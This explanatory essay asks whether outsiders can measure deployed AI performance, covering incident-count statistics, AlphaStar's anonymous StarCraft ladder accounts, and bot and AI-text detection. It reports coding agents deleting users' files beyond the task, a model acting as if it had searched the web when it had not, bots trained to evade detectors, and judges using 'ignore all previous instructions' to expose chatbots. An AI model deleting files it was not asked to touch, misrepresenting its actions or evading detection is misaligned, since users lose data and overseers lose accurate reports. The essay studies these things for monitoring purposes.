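# Can outside observers reliably track a deployed AI system's real-world performance?

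## What an outside observer sees and what must be inferred

Outside observers track an AI system without access to the internal records of its operator, the company or person that runs the system and could keep a full record of its use. They work from what becomes public: game replays, screenshots, driving logs, complaints, and the system's answers to test queries. Regulators, journalists, academics and paying customers are often in this position. Sometimes they don't know which AI produced the material they are examining, or whether an AI produced it at all.

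Suppose an outside observer wants to know whether Claude, Anthropic's AI model, accidentally deletes programmers' files more often this month than last. Claude can run commands on a user's own computer, and in 2026 several users lost data that way. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that in August the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB, including a week's work, during the test of a script meant to clean up temporary folders. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same case, explains how it happened. The agent was clearing out a test area that held 614 Windows folders, which were really pointers to the developer's working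 files. It followed the pointers and erased 48,218 files that it should have left alone. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another loss.

To compare how often Claude deleted files against users' wishes in two different months, an observer would need the number of sessions each month in which Claude could delete files, the number of those that ended in an unwanted deletion, and some assurance that "Claude" referred to the same model throughout. Anthropic could probably get the session counts and model versions from its logs. Unwanted deletions would be harder to count, even for Anthropic, because it is easier to tell from a log that a file was deleted than that the user objected.

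The denominator is the total amount of use that produced the reported events, such as the number of games, miles or conversations. The September case has a tiny one. InternetUA reports that the developer ran eleven jobs and that the first ten went fine. That gives a rough failure rate of one in eleven, but the developer posted on Reddit because the eleventh job failed, and few people post about eleven clean runs. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a distortion caused by the difference between what happens and what people notice and report.

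Even regulators with legal powers can lack the data to calculate a crash rate. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, collects reports of crashes involving automated driving, but warns that the figures don't account for how many vehicles a manufacturer has on the road or how far they drive. Manufacturers have this information but don't currently report it to the agency. Mileage alone might not be enough to compare safety, because severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference takes hundreds of millions of miles, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026).

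### Which system was it?

An anonymous deployment is an AI system in real use whose presence, maker or version is not disclosed to the people who encounter it. An outside observer needs different methods to infer each of these.

An AI may play or post among people as though it were one of them, as DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar did in online matches in 2019. Observers must then infer whether an AI is present at all. When a developer offers a model to the public under a codename, observers know they are dealing with an AI but must infer who developed it.

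A product's name also doesn't always show which version is running, and this is the gap users are most likely to miss. Guillemot had asked a model called Claude Fable to write the cleanup script, and Fable then started a second copy of itself to check the script for flaws. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's software then classed the work as risky and switched the session to an older model, Opus 5, and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 ran the test that destroyed the files. A user who remembered only the model they started with would have blamed Fable.

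Attribution means deciding which system, and which version of it, produced an observed output or act. Often even the AI's causal role is in doubt. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of public incidents involving AI agents, meaning systems that act through software tools. Although every record had to have a source and a supporting quotation, the registry marks 113 of them, nearly a quarter, as debatable on what causal role the AI played. That count does not include doubts about which version was involved.

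### Capability, rate and change

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a system's capability roughly as what it would usually succeed at if it tried. They contrast this with propensity, the system's tendency to behave in a certain way. For example, a model may be able to explain how to make a bioweapon and still refrain. In use, a propensity shows up as a rate, such as the number of deletions per thousand sessions. One authenticated recording is strong evidence that a behavior can happen, but recordings alone, however many, don't show how often it does. Capability and rate can both change over time, and detecting a change is a separate task with its own requirements.

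A rate also depends on the conditions of use as much as on the model. If more people start giving Claude cleanup jobs, deletions per session will probably rise even if the model hasn't changed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, ran automated graders over about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models. Misbehaviour rates often varied more during the life of one model than between successive models, though an outsider would have seen only that the product's name stayed the same. The researchers caution that OpenAI was also adjusting the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) and other settings during those months, so they can't say how much of the variation came from users.

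### From event to count

Several steps separate a deletion on someone's machine from a number in an observer's spreadsheet. The event happens. Somebody notices it and reports it somewhere the observer can find. The observer attributes it to a system, classifies it as the kind of event under study, and counts it. Real cases drop out at every step, and some false ones get in. As a formula:

$$E[C] = N \times r \times s_{n} \times s_{r} \times s_{a} + F$$

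$E[C]$ is the expected count, $N$ is the number of uses, and $r$ is the true rate of the event per use. People notice a share $s_n$ of the events and report a share $s_r$ of those they notice. The observer correctly attributes and classifies a share $s_a$ of the reported events. $F$ is the number of false reports that end up in the count, such as hoaxes, users' own mistakes, and failures of another company's model.

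Suppose, hypothetically, that Claude runs 10 million sessions in a month and wrongly deletes files in 2 of every 100,000, or 200 sessions. Users notice half of these deletions and post about 5% of those they notice, and the observer correctly classifies 80% of those posts. That leaves four real reports, and one hoax brings the count to five. If the count rises to nine the next month, the cause could be twice as many sessions, twice the deletion rate, users being twice as likely to post after a story like September's circulated, users noticing every deletion instead of half, or four more hoaxes. The rise could also be due to chance. If reports arrive independently and the expected count is five, about one month in fifteen will have nine or more.

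More reports of the same sort would not help. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied how residents of New York and Chicago report problems such as damaged street trees. They proved that an analyst who discards repeat reports of the same incident can't separate how often incidents occur from how often people report them. So they used the repeats, because once one report establishes that an incident exists, the rate of further reports about it shows how readily people in that neighbourhood report. They found that some neighbourhoods report three times as fast as others.

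That method only works for events that several unconnected people can see. It might work for a service outage, but usually only one person sees a wiped home directory. Duplicate reports from several outlets carrying the same story are no substitute. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 such duplicates out of 602 candidate reports, and they point out that these can't be used to determine how many events went undisclosed, because the channels overlap and were not a random sample.

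Epidemiologists have estimated how many cases are lost along the same chain. Sick people may not see a doctor or give a specimen, and the laboratory may not test for the right germ. In *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimated how many illnesses occur for each one that a laboratory confirms. This multiplier for missed diagnoses is 1.7 for invasive *Listeria*, which makes people so ill that most seek care, and 52.8 for *Campylobacter*. The epidemiologists got their multipliers from population surveys, laboratory surveys and active surveillance of about 15% of the US population. Without similar data on AI users, we can only guess that a wiped disk is usually recorded, like a *Listeria* infection, and that a subtly wrong answer is usually missed, like a *Campylobacter* infection.

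An observer can track change more easily than absolute levels. If the share of incidents that gets counted is unknown but steady, it cancels when one month's count is divided by another's. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares trends instead of absolute levels partly for this reason. The resulting ratio still combines changes in use with changes in the incident rate, so the observer needs at least an estimate of how use has grown to separate them.

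The shares may well change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that single incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Publicity can have the opposite effect. The US drug regulator, the FDA, lists it among the influences on whether people report side effects, and states that the reports it receives can't be used to calculate how often side effects occur. Reports also lag events by days to months, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes, so in a month-to-month comparison the latest month tends to look better than it will once the late reports are in.

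The choice of what to count as one event can affect the results more than all of this. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public incident database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found two matches for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but three of the twelve were reports of safety tests and three were composite accounts covering many people. When they estimated the number of harmful conversations behind each entry, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

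### How many flags are real

An observer sorting through posts or transcripts needs a test to pick out the true cases, such as a careful reader, detection software or another language model. The test's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of true cases among everything examined.

These three numbers fix the chance that a flagged case is real. Write $p$ for the base rate, $\text{se}$ for sensitivity and $\text{sp}$ for specificity, and examine $M$ cases. There are $pM$ true ones, of which the test flags $\text{se} \cdot pM$. There are $(1-p)M$ non-cases, of which it wrongly flags $(1-\text{sp})(1-p)M$. Divide the true flags by all the flags, and $M$ cancels:

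$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\text{se}\cdot p}{\text{se}\cdot p + (1-\text{sp})(1-p)}$$

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) applies Bayes' rule to an imaginary detector of AI-written essays with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, in a setting where 1% of essays are AI-written. Out of 10,000 essays, 100 are AI-written, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 human essays, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 flags are therefore correct, about 16%. If half of the essays were AI-written, 95% of the detector's flags would be correct.

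Real tools can do worse. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of language models that check citations, found that at a base rate of 2%, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags were correct. By the same formula, the model was only about twice as likely to flag a bad citation as a good one. People are poor at doing this calculation in their heads. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 86 physicians and students eight medical problems of this form, and between 65% and 93% of them got each one wrong.

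The relevant base rate is the share of true cases in the material the observer searches. True cases may be common among posts complaining that Claude deleted someone's files, but they are surely rare among all sessions, so a test run on every session would produce far more false alarms than true detections.

A test whose flags are mostly wrong can still yield a decent rate, provided its error rates are known. In Schnell's example the detector flags 5.9% of essays, and some algebra recovers the true share:

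$$p = \frac{\text{flagged share} - (1-\text{sp})}{\text{se}+\text{sp}-1} = \frac{0.059-0.05}{0.90} = 0.01$$

The estimate depends heavily on the specificity, though. If the specificity were really 94%, the same 5.9% would imply a share slightly below zero. An observer could also easily mistake a real change for noise, since doubling the true share to 2% would raise the flags by only 15%, from 590 to 680.

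### What "reliable" means

Outside tracking is reliable to the extent that its answers are roughly correct, come with a known error, and rest on a method that can show when they are wrong. The OpenAI study is an unusually clean test of this. Williams and colleagues took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, had newer models write the final reply, and estimated from the results how often those models misbehave in real use. The estimates differed from the measured rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates built on OpenAI's own recent conversations. Using the WildChat estimates to pick the better-behaved of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time. These estimates are rough, but anyone using the method now has some idea of how large the error is, at least for ChatGPT.

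OpenAI could compare the estimates with its own records. The same records showed that one of the company's private forecasts was far too low. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI had forecast that this misbehaviour would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but it occurred 35.2 times. An outsider who had made the same forecast would have had no such records to check it against.

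An observer can decline to give a number when nobody can check it and the evidence is thin. Mengesha and colleagues make this a formal outcome, called principled abstention, for cases where the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude or experts can't agree on a range. The question about Claude and deleted files falls into that category because the evidence is a few news stories with no session counts.

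## A test with a known answer: AlphaStar among human players in 2019

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases in real time, with most of the enemy's moves hidden. In the summer of 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI company, entered its program AlphaStar in the game's European online rankings without saying which accounts it was using. Players tried to find the accounts and work out how good the program was. At the end of October DeepMind published its results and recordings of the games, so we can check the players' conclusions.

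### The ladder and the blind trial

In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, ten games to none. Many spectators thought it had won through speed. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) counted commands in recordings of the games against MaNa and mostly agreed, finding that AlphaStar sustained command rates in battle that no human in the sample clearly reached. For the 2019 trial, DeepMind capped AlphaStar at 22 actions in any five seconds and made it view the map through a camera, as humans do.

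The trial took place on the ladder, the game's ranked competition, where software pairs players of similar strength. Each player has a matchmaking rating, or MMR, that rises after a win and falls after a loss. Ratings sort players into seven leagues, from Bronze up to Master and Grandmaster. Korzekwa describes Grandmaster as the top 200 players in each region, which fits the worldwide limit of 800 given by Chen, Aitchison and Sweetser in *SC2 League Prediction*. About 90,000 people on the European server had played enough to be placed in a league.

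In July, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, an announcement by the game's publisher, Blizzard, invited players to opt in to matches against AlphaStar. Normal matchmaking might then pair them with AlphaStar, and the result would count towards their rating, but Blizzard would not tell them when this happened. DeepMind wanted to see how AlphaStar did against people using their usual mix of strategies, but an opponent who recognised the program could look for its weaknesses. MaNa had done this in a live match in January, when he beat a newer version by exploiting its poor handling of its own army.

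Blizzard also did not disclose when or how often AlphaStar would play. Players knew that an AI was on the European ladder, but not how many accounts it had or what they were called.

### How players found the accounts

The most useful evidence came from replays. A StarCraft replay records every command both players gave, which lets the game rebuild the whole match, so a player can later watch the opponent's side. Korzekwa describes how Lowko, a Dutch StarCraft streamer, did this after an opponent behaved strangely near the end of a match it was clearly losing. It had lifted its buildings off the ground and air-dropped workers into Lowko's base to fight. The replay showed that the opponent had played the entire match without control groups, the hotkeys people use to select a set of units quickly. Korzekwa knew of nobody who played at a high level without them.

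Other players posted suspicious replays on Reddit, and by 28 July they had settled on three accounts, according to *Where's AlphaStar?* (Gong, 2019). All three had "barcode" names made up only of capital I's and small l's, which look almost identical on screen. None used visible control groups, the sets of units that players assign to hotkeys. One Reddit user argued that this was because AlphaStar sent its commands straight to the game through a programming interface. Gong cautioned that nobody knew whether the missing control groups were a reliable sign, but they turned out to be. DeepMind's paper on the results, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), explains that AlphaStar could select any set of units directly, so it didn't need hotkeys.

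The accounts' public match histories gave players another clue. All three had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, as Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* later reported when it confirmed they were AlphaStar's. Each account also played only one of the game's three races: Protoss, Terran or Zerg. *A new Star is born* (Daub, 2019), a student report written before DeepMind published, decoded the account names as the binary numbers 31, 32 and 33 by reading each I as 0 and each l as 1.

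The three names are unlikely to be consecutive by chance. There are 4,096 possible twelve-character barcodes, and three picked at random would be consecutive only about once in 2.8 million tries. The real odds are less extreme, because people don't choose names at random and players would have been just as struck by some other pattern. Still, the names are strong evidence that one owner set up all three accounts. They are much weaker evidence that the owner was an AI lab, since a person can open three accounts too. Players needed the missing control groups and the odd play to infer that an AI lab was involved.

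### Why one clue was not enough

Suppose a clue fits all three AI accounts and only one human in 1,000. Among 90,000 players, it would also fit about 90 humans, so only about 3% of the matching accounts would be AlphaStar's. Adding a second clue that fits one human in 100 would cut the expected number of human matches to about one, but only if the two clues are unrelated among humans.

Some of the clues were probably related. Kotaku Australia reported that top players often keep separate barcode accounts so rivals can't study their strategies before a tournament. A professional's new account might therefore have a barcode name, a short history and a very high win rate, as AlphaStar's did. The lack of control groups was a better clue because strong human players rely on them.

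Some players suspected opponents on much less evidence. In a Blizzard forum thread called *AlphaStar in the Ladder*, a Gold league player, well below Master, thought two of their first five opponents were AIs. One had almost never clicked the same command twice, and the other had responded to attacks better than Gold players usually do.

The claim to have met AlphaStar twice in five games was almost certainly wrong about at least one of the opponents. DeepMind tested three versions of AlphaStar with each of the three races, for 30, 60 and 30 games, or 360 games in all. A poster in another thread, *AlphaStar paper is out*, said tens of thousands of games were played on the ladder each day. Even at 10,000 a day, AlphaStar would have played only about one in 800 of a single month's games. The odds were better for someone at the right level at the right time, but two meetings in five games would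 still have been very unlikely.

People who have been told to expect an AI can see one in a human's play. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), participants watched a tournament match between two human professionals and were told, falsely, that one was an AI. They were generally convinced. One remarked that the player "must have been programmed to spam", and another took human-like behaviour to be an AI imitating a human. The experiment studied how people make sense of an AI's play, so it gives no error rate for ladder players trying to spot one. But Blizzard's announcement had also primed those players, though more weakly, by telling them they might face an AI.

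### How good were the players' numbers?

Gong reported that two of the accounts had won 53 of their 60 games and the third 52. Daub gave about 52 of 60 for each. The number of games was right. Vinyals and colleagues confirm that the intermediate version, which had trained for 27 days, played 60 games with each race. Korzekwa later estimated that the accounts won 90–95% of their matches early on, which looks a little high next to these win rates of 87–88%. By then the accounts' pages had stopped showing results, and Korzekwa was relying partly on memory.

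Sixty games are still a small sample. If AlphaStar's chance of winning a game was 80%, it could easily have won 52 of 60 through luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of chances that fit the result reasonably well. For $k$ wins in $n$ games, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, one standard version (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

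For 52 wins in 60 this gives about 76% to 93%.

The formula assumes the same chance of winning in every game, but the ladder is designed to prevent that. Each of the three accounts started without a rating, beat weaker opponents, and moved up to stronger ones. If matchmaking works well and there are enough strong opponents, almost all players end up winning about half their games, regardless of skill. AlphaStar's 88% win rate partly reflects how far below its true level it started.

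A rating corrects for this by taking each opponent's strength into account. Under Blizzard's model, as Vinyals and colleagues give it, a player rated $r$ beats an opponent rated $r_i$ with probability

$$P(\text{win}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{r - r_i}{568}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal ratings give a 50% chance, a lead of 144 points gives 60%, and a lead of 568 points gives 84%. To rate the final version of AlphaStar, which had trained for 44 days, DeepMind looked for the value of $r$ that made its actual wins and losses most likely. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to TLO's last 200 matches and got 6,334, against an average of 6,336 reported by the ladder itself.

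The final version won 61 of its 90 games. The midpoint ratings below come from the forum thread *AlphaStar paper is out*, and the final wins and ratings come from Vinyals and colleagues. The intervals are calculated with the formula above.

| Race | Midpoint rating | Final version: wins | 95% interval for win rate | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,066 | 25 of 30 | 66–93% | 6,275 |
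| Terran | 5,621 | 18 of 30 | 42–75% | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 5,920 | 18 of 30 | 42–75% | 5,835 |

AlphaStar's average rating rose by about 180 points while its win rate fell from 88% to 68%, because it was now playing much stronger people. Someone who tracked only the win rate would have concluded that the program had got worse. Win rate also hides the difference between its results as Terran and as Zerg. AlphaStar won 18 of 30 games with each, but its Terran rating is 213 points higher because its opponents in those games were roughly that much better.

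A rating based on thirty games also has a margin of error of about 260 to 300 points either way, by a rough calculation that treats all opponents as equally strong. The gap between the Terran and Zerg ratings could therefore be due to luck, and so could the average rise of 180 points, which has a margin of error of about 200. DeepMind had better evidence of improvement from its internal tournaments, but players couldn't see those.

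Gong and Daub say the early accounts reached Master league, while Korzekwa says they reached Grandmaster. They may have checked different accounts, or checked on different days. DeepMind counted its final Zerg version, rated 5,835, as Grandmaster level. By that standard, two of the three midpoint ratings qualify, but Terran's may not.

Korzekwa's overall judgement held up well. In mid-September, six weeks before the results came out, Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar was probably winning most of its games against Grandmasters but wasn't rated highly enough to be the favourite in a rematch with TLO. All three published ratings are below TLO's 6,334. By Blizzard's formula, AlphaStar would beat TLO about 46% of the time as Protoss, 31% as Terran and 19% as Zerg, though the Protoss figure is too close to 50% to settle who would be favourite.

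Korzekwa also noticed from players' replays that AlphaStar now acted more slowly than it had in December, with peaks of up to 380 actions per minute. AlphaStar had slowed down, but that peak figure was probably too low. Vinyals and colleagues report peaks between 571 and 823, depending on the race. The figures may differ because Vinyals and colleagues measured over shorter intervals, but a handful of games will also usually miss the fastest moments in a larger set.

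Guessing how strong AlphaStar was from DeepMind's behaviour worked less well. In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, Irpan (2019) called a July forecast that AlphaStar would beat everyone in blind games "rather decidedly wrong". DeepMind usually announced things only when it was very confident, so Irpan had taken the ladder trial as a sign that the program was already unbeatable.

### What discovery did to the test

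Players identified the three accounts as AlphaStar's after about 50 games on each, and DeepMind stopped that round at 60. Vinyals and colleagues say the ratings were still rising at that point, so the midpoint version was probably better than its ratings suggest. This makes its comparison with the final version even less certain.

Because players had discovered AlphaStar, DeepMind also had to change how it measured performance. For the final version, it spread the games over several accounts, partly to avoid identification, and based their starting ratings on the midpoint results. It could then no longer use the ladder's own running rating, so it calculated one from the match results. The check on TLO suggests that this method is sound, but DeepMind still had to use different methods for the two versions it wanted to compare.

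Opponents may have played differently once the names were out, and they had reason to. Daub noted that unusual strategies had succeeded against AlphaStar, and that it had trouble with flying units. Raza Sekha, a British professional quoted in BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2*, described a game AlphaStar lost because it didn't adapt to an army of only air units. But barcode names are hard to tell apart on a loading screen, so even a player who had read the Reddit threads might not have been sure they were facing AlphaStar. Only the last ten games on each account came after the discovery, and 30 games in total are too few to show anything but a large change.

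Some players thought the blind trial was unfair. A commenter in *Blog post* (2019), a discussion of the results on a StarCraft fan site, objected that people prepare for the way humans play and AlphaStar plays differently. Another, in *AlphaStar paper is out*, predicted that its ratings would drop fast once opponents could study it. That might well be true, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions don't directly test how well AlphaStar would do against opponents who play it repeatedly and try to exploit it. The published ratings measure how it does against strong players who don't know they are playing it.

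### Did anyone find the final version?

Scientific American reports that DeepMind began switching accounts regularly after the discovery. There is little sign that players kept track of the new accounts. Daub wrote that AlphaStar had stopped playing on the ladder and that its creators were probably improving it. A poster in *AlphaStar paper is out* noted that there had been two rounds of testing, but seems to have learned this from the paper. In September, Korzekwa described a set of accounts that players had identified "early on" and mentioned no later ones.

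Individual players may have recognised AlphaStar. Sekha told the BBC about playing against it, though the article doesn't explain how Sekha knew. The article says opponents learned AlphaStar's identity after each game, but that contradicts Blizzard's stated plan, and if it were true, nobody would have needed to search replays for missing control groups.

Players also seem to have missed the earliest version, which had learned only by imitating human games. It played 30 games with each race on three fresh accounts. Its average rating of 3,699 put it above 84% of players, but that was not high enough to attract much attention. If players found only the midpoint accounts, they identified three accounts and missed at least five, assuming that "several" means two or more. Their sensitivity would be below 40% counted by account, or exactly 50% counted by game.

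Measuring how accurately players identified AlphaStar would require a list of everyone they suspected of being it that summer. DeepMind published the raw match data and replays of every online game, so researchers could check the list against them and count the correct identifications, the AlphaStar accounts players missed and the humans they wrongly suspected.

DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (2019), links to the full set of replays. The accounts that players suspected of being AlphaStar are harder to find, because players named them in scattered forum threads and videos.

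### What made the case easy

The players had advantages that people tracking an AI system rarely have. Blizzard had told them that an AI would soon be playing and in which region. Every match had a clear winner. The match histories included the games that nobody had posted, so the win rate didn't depend on which games people found interesting. People who collect reports of files deleted by Claude have no similar record of the sessions that nobody reported.

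AlphaStar also stayed the same while people watched it. Blizzard said that AlphaStar would not learn from its ladder games, and each midpoint account ran one fixed version for one race. An observer could add up 60 results and know that they all came from the same program, which users of a commercial chatbot usually can't do.

DeepMind also made the accounts easier to find by giving them consecutive numbers for names and having them play the same number of games. Players' success in identifying those accounts is poor evidence that they could identify accounts whose operator tried harder to hide them, and their apparent failure to identify the final version suggests that they couldn't.

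Even good records leave some questions unanswered. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) argues that contests like AlphaStar's reveal little about an AI's particular strengths and weaknesses, partly because humans and programs control the game so differently. An observer can't tell from a rating of 6,275 how much of AlphaStar's success came from good decisions and how much from precise control.

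Game records also don't show who is behind an account. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this problem in another online strategy game. The researchers recalculated ratings from all the available ranked games and merged human accounts only when a player or a member of their team had confirmed the owner. After they set aside their own AI and three known bots, 14,613 identities remained. They could not rule out that some of these were also bots, or that some people appeared more than once.

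## Telling whether an account or text comes from an AI

Blizzard had told StarCraft players that an AI was on the ladder, but people usually get no such notice about a stranger's forum account or a student's essay. They can use their own judgement, software that scores accounts, or software that scores text. Researchers have measured how often each method is wrong, and the error rates depend heavily on which AI and which humans they tested.

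### People in conversation

In the standard Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then says which one is the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) analysed 1,023 five-minute games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Judges picked it as the human in 73% of its games. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which had the same instructions, in 56% of its games.

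The instructions made a big difference. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to convince the judge that it was human but didn't give it a character to play, judges identified it correctly in 64% of games. They identified GPT-4o, an older model, in 79% of games and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 77%. So people can often spot a machine if its operator hasn't worked on making it seem human.

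More time didn't help much. In a repeat with 15-minute games and 205 new participants, judges were right 41% of the time against GPT-5. Knowing about language models or often using chatbots made no consistent difference. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried this, though, and those who did may just have been better judges.

A forum reader usually can't question the author and has no known human to compare them with. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), is a little closer to that situation because each judge talked to only one partner, for five minutes. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, but they called real people human only 67% of the time, which gives them a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of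 67% for detecting AI. They were only 1.4 times as likely to give a verdict of "AI" for GPT-4 as for a person, so that verdict is very weak evidence that a partner is an AI.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested whether people would spot an AI more easily in Finnish, where the researchers expected a model to have more trouble with language and culture. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. That is too few games to rule out a modest advantage for the judges, but there is no sign of a large one.

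AI may still be easier to detect in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified 73% of spoken dialogues correctly. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%, and the best scored 63%.

### Software that scores accounts

Botometer, once the most popular bot detector in social science, gave each Twitter account a score from 0 (most likely human) to 1 (most likely a bot). Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected its daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. Nearly half were easy cases, such as self-declared bots and members of the US Congress and the German parliament. Botometer's creators had labelled the rest by hand.

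Botometer ranked accounts fairly well. Given a random bot and a random human, it gave the bot the higher score about 85% of the time. But counting bots requires a cut-off score, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested 0.76, the cut-off from an earlier study. They assumed that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. At that cut-off, 41% of the accounts Botometer flagged were human, and it missed about 80% of the bots. When the humans were all German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human, and it missed about 90% of the bots.

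These results imply that Botometer wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of human accounts. Many of the accounts it flagged were still human, because humans were the large majority and the tool caught few bots.

Botometer's creators suggested that some of the politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians Botometer had flagged and found one such account, which automatically shared the politician's Facebook posts on Twitter. Most of the others had barely tweeted. Over the three months, 27% of the self-described bots also scored above the cut-off on some days and below it on others, so a study's count could depend on the day it was run.

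High accuracy on a public collection of bots is also weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere. Fast Company Middle East reports that Zachary Schutzman, a researcher at MIT, got about 99% accuracy on one such collection with a very simple model, probably because the bots and humans in it differed in some obvious way that wouldn't separate them elsewhere. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors on people who post as often as bots do, so that detectors can't rely on posting frequency.

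### Why old error rates may not hold for new bots

A detector's measured sensitivity depends on the clues left by the bots it was tested on. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) examines bots that learn to avoid leaving such clues. It uses data from a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots that had learned by trial and error to spread political messages without setting off a bot detector.

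Two conventional detectors that had been 75–97% accurate on older collections of bots were only 39–56% accurate on the new ones. One version labeled every account a bot and was right 51% of the time. About half of the accounts in that comparison must therefore have been bots, so random guessing would have been about as accurate as the detectors.

The human participants did somewhat better. They reported 77 accounts as bots, of which 42 were, and never reported the other 38 bots. An account with one report had a 47% chance of being a bot, and an account with two had a 63% chance. Participants did not improve over the five days, but nobody told them whether their reports were right.

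People and software mostly picked out different accounts, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. One detector also improved a lot after La Gatta and colleagues retrained it on labelled accounts from the experiment. Outside observers can rarely do this, because retraining requires new bots that someone has already identified.

Some researchers hope to detect bots from profile data instead of posts, because a language model can rewrite a bot's posts but can't change when the account was created. Katyal tested this approach on 2,432 Twitter accounts in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026). A classifier that used account age, follower counts and other profile data rated a random bot as more likely to be a bot than a random human 97.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a classifier that used text. When Katyal edited the bots' tweets to look more like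 people's, only the text classifier got worse.

That last result was guaranteed, since the edits didn't touch the profiles. The accounts are also from around 2018. Of the humans, 46% had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, so the classifier may partly be separating bots from prominent people. That would make it less useful for spotting a bot among ordinary users.

Profile data looks less useful for detecting newer bots. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) trained detectors on some collections of accounts and tested them on two others. Four simple detectors based on profiles scored 48–68% on bots collected in 2020, but only 23–36% on a 2023 collection of bots run by language models. (The score averages how well a detector does on bots and on humans.) A detector based on the text of posts scored 49%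 on the 2020 collection and 80% on the 2023 one. The paper's own method, which combines profiles with summaries of each account's posts, scored 77% and 94%. But nobody could have known in advance which simple detector would fail on which bots.

Specificity can change too, even if the bots stay the same. Botometer did much better when the humans were American politicians than when they were German ones.

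### Software that scores text

Detectors of machine-written text work best when an AI wrote the whole text and nobody edited it. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts from before 2022 and on texts generated by recent models, and neither made a mistake. With only 200 human texts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would matter to someone checking thousands of essays.

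In a larger test, reported in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram raised even fewer false alarms, flagging only one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. But it missed 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences. The miss rate also depended strongly on which version of which language model had rewritten the abstracts.

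A detector's measured error rate depends partly on what counts as AI text. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) asked language models to make extremely minor edits to human writing. After edits by one small model, GPTZero flagged 65% of the texts as AI, Pangram 43% and ZeroGPT 32%. The researchers counted these as false positives because people had written nearly all of the text. A teacher who forbids any use of AI might count them as correct. Error rates from two studies are comparable only if both define AI text the same way.

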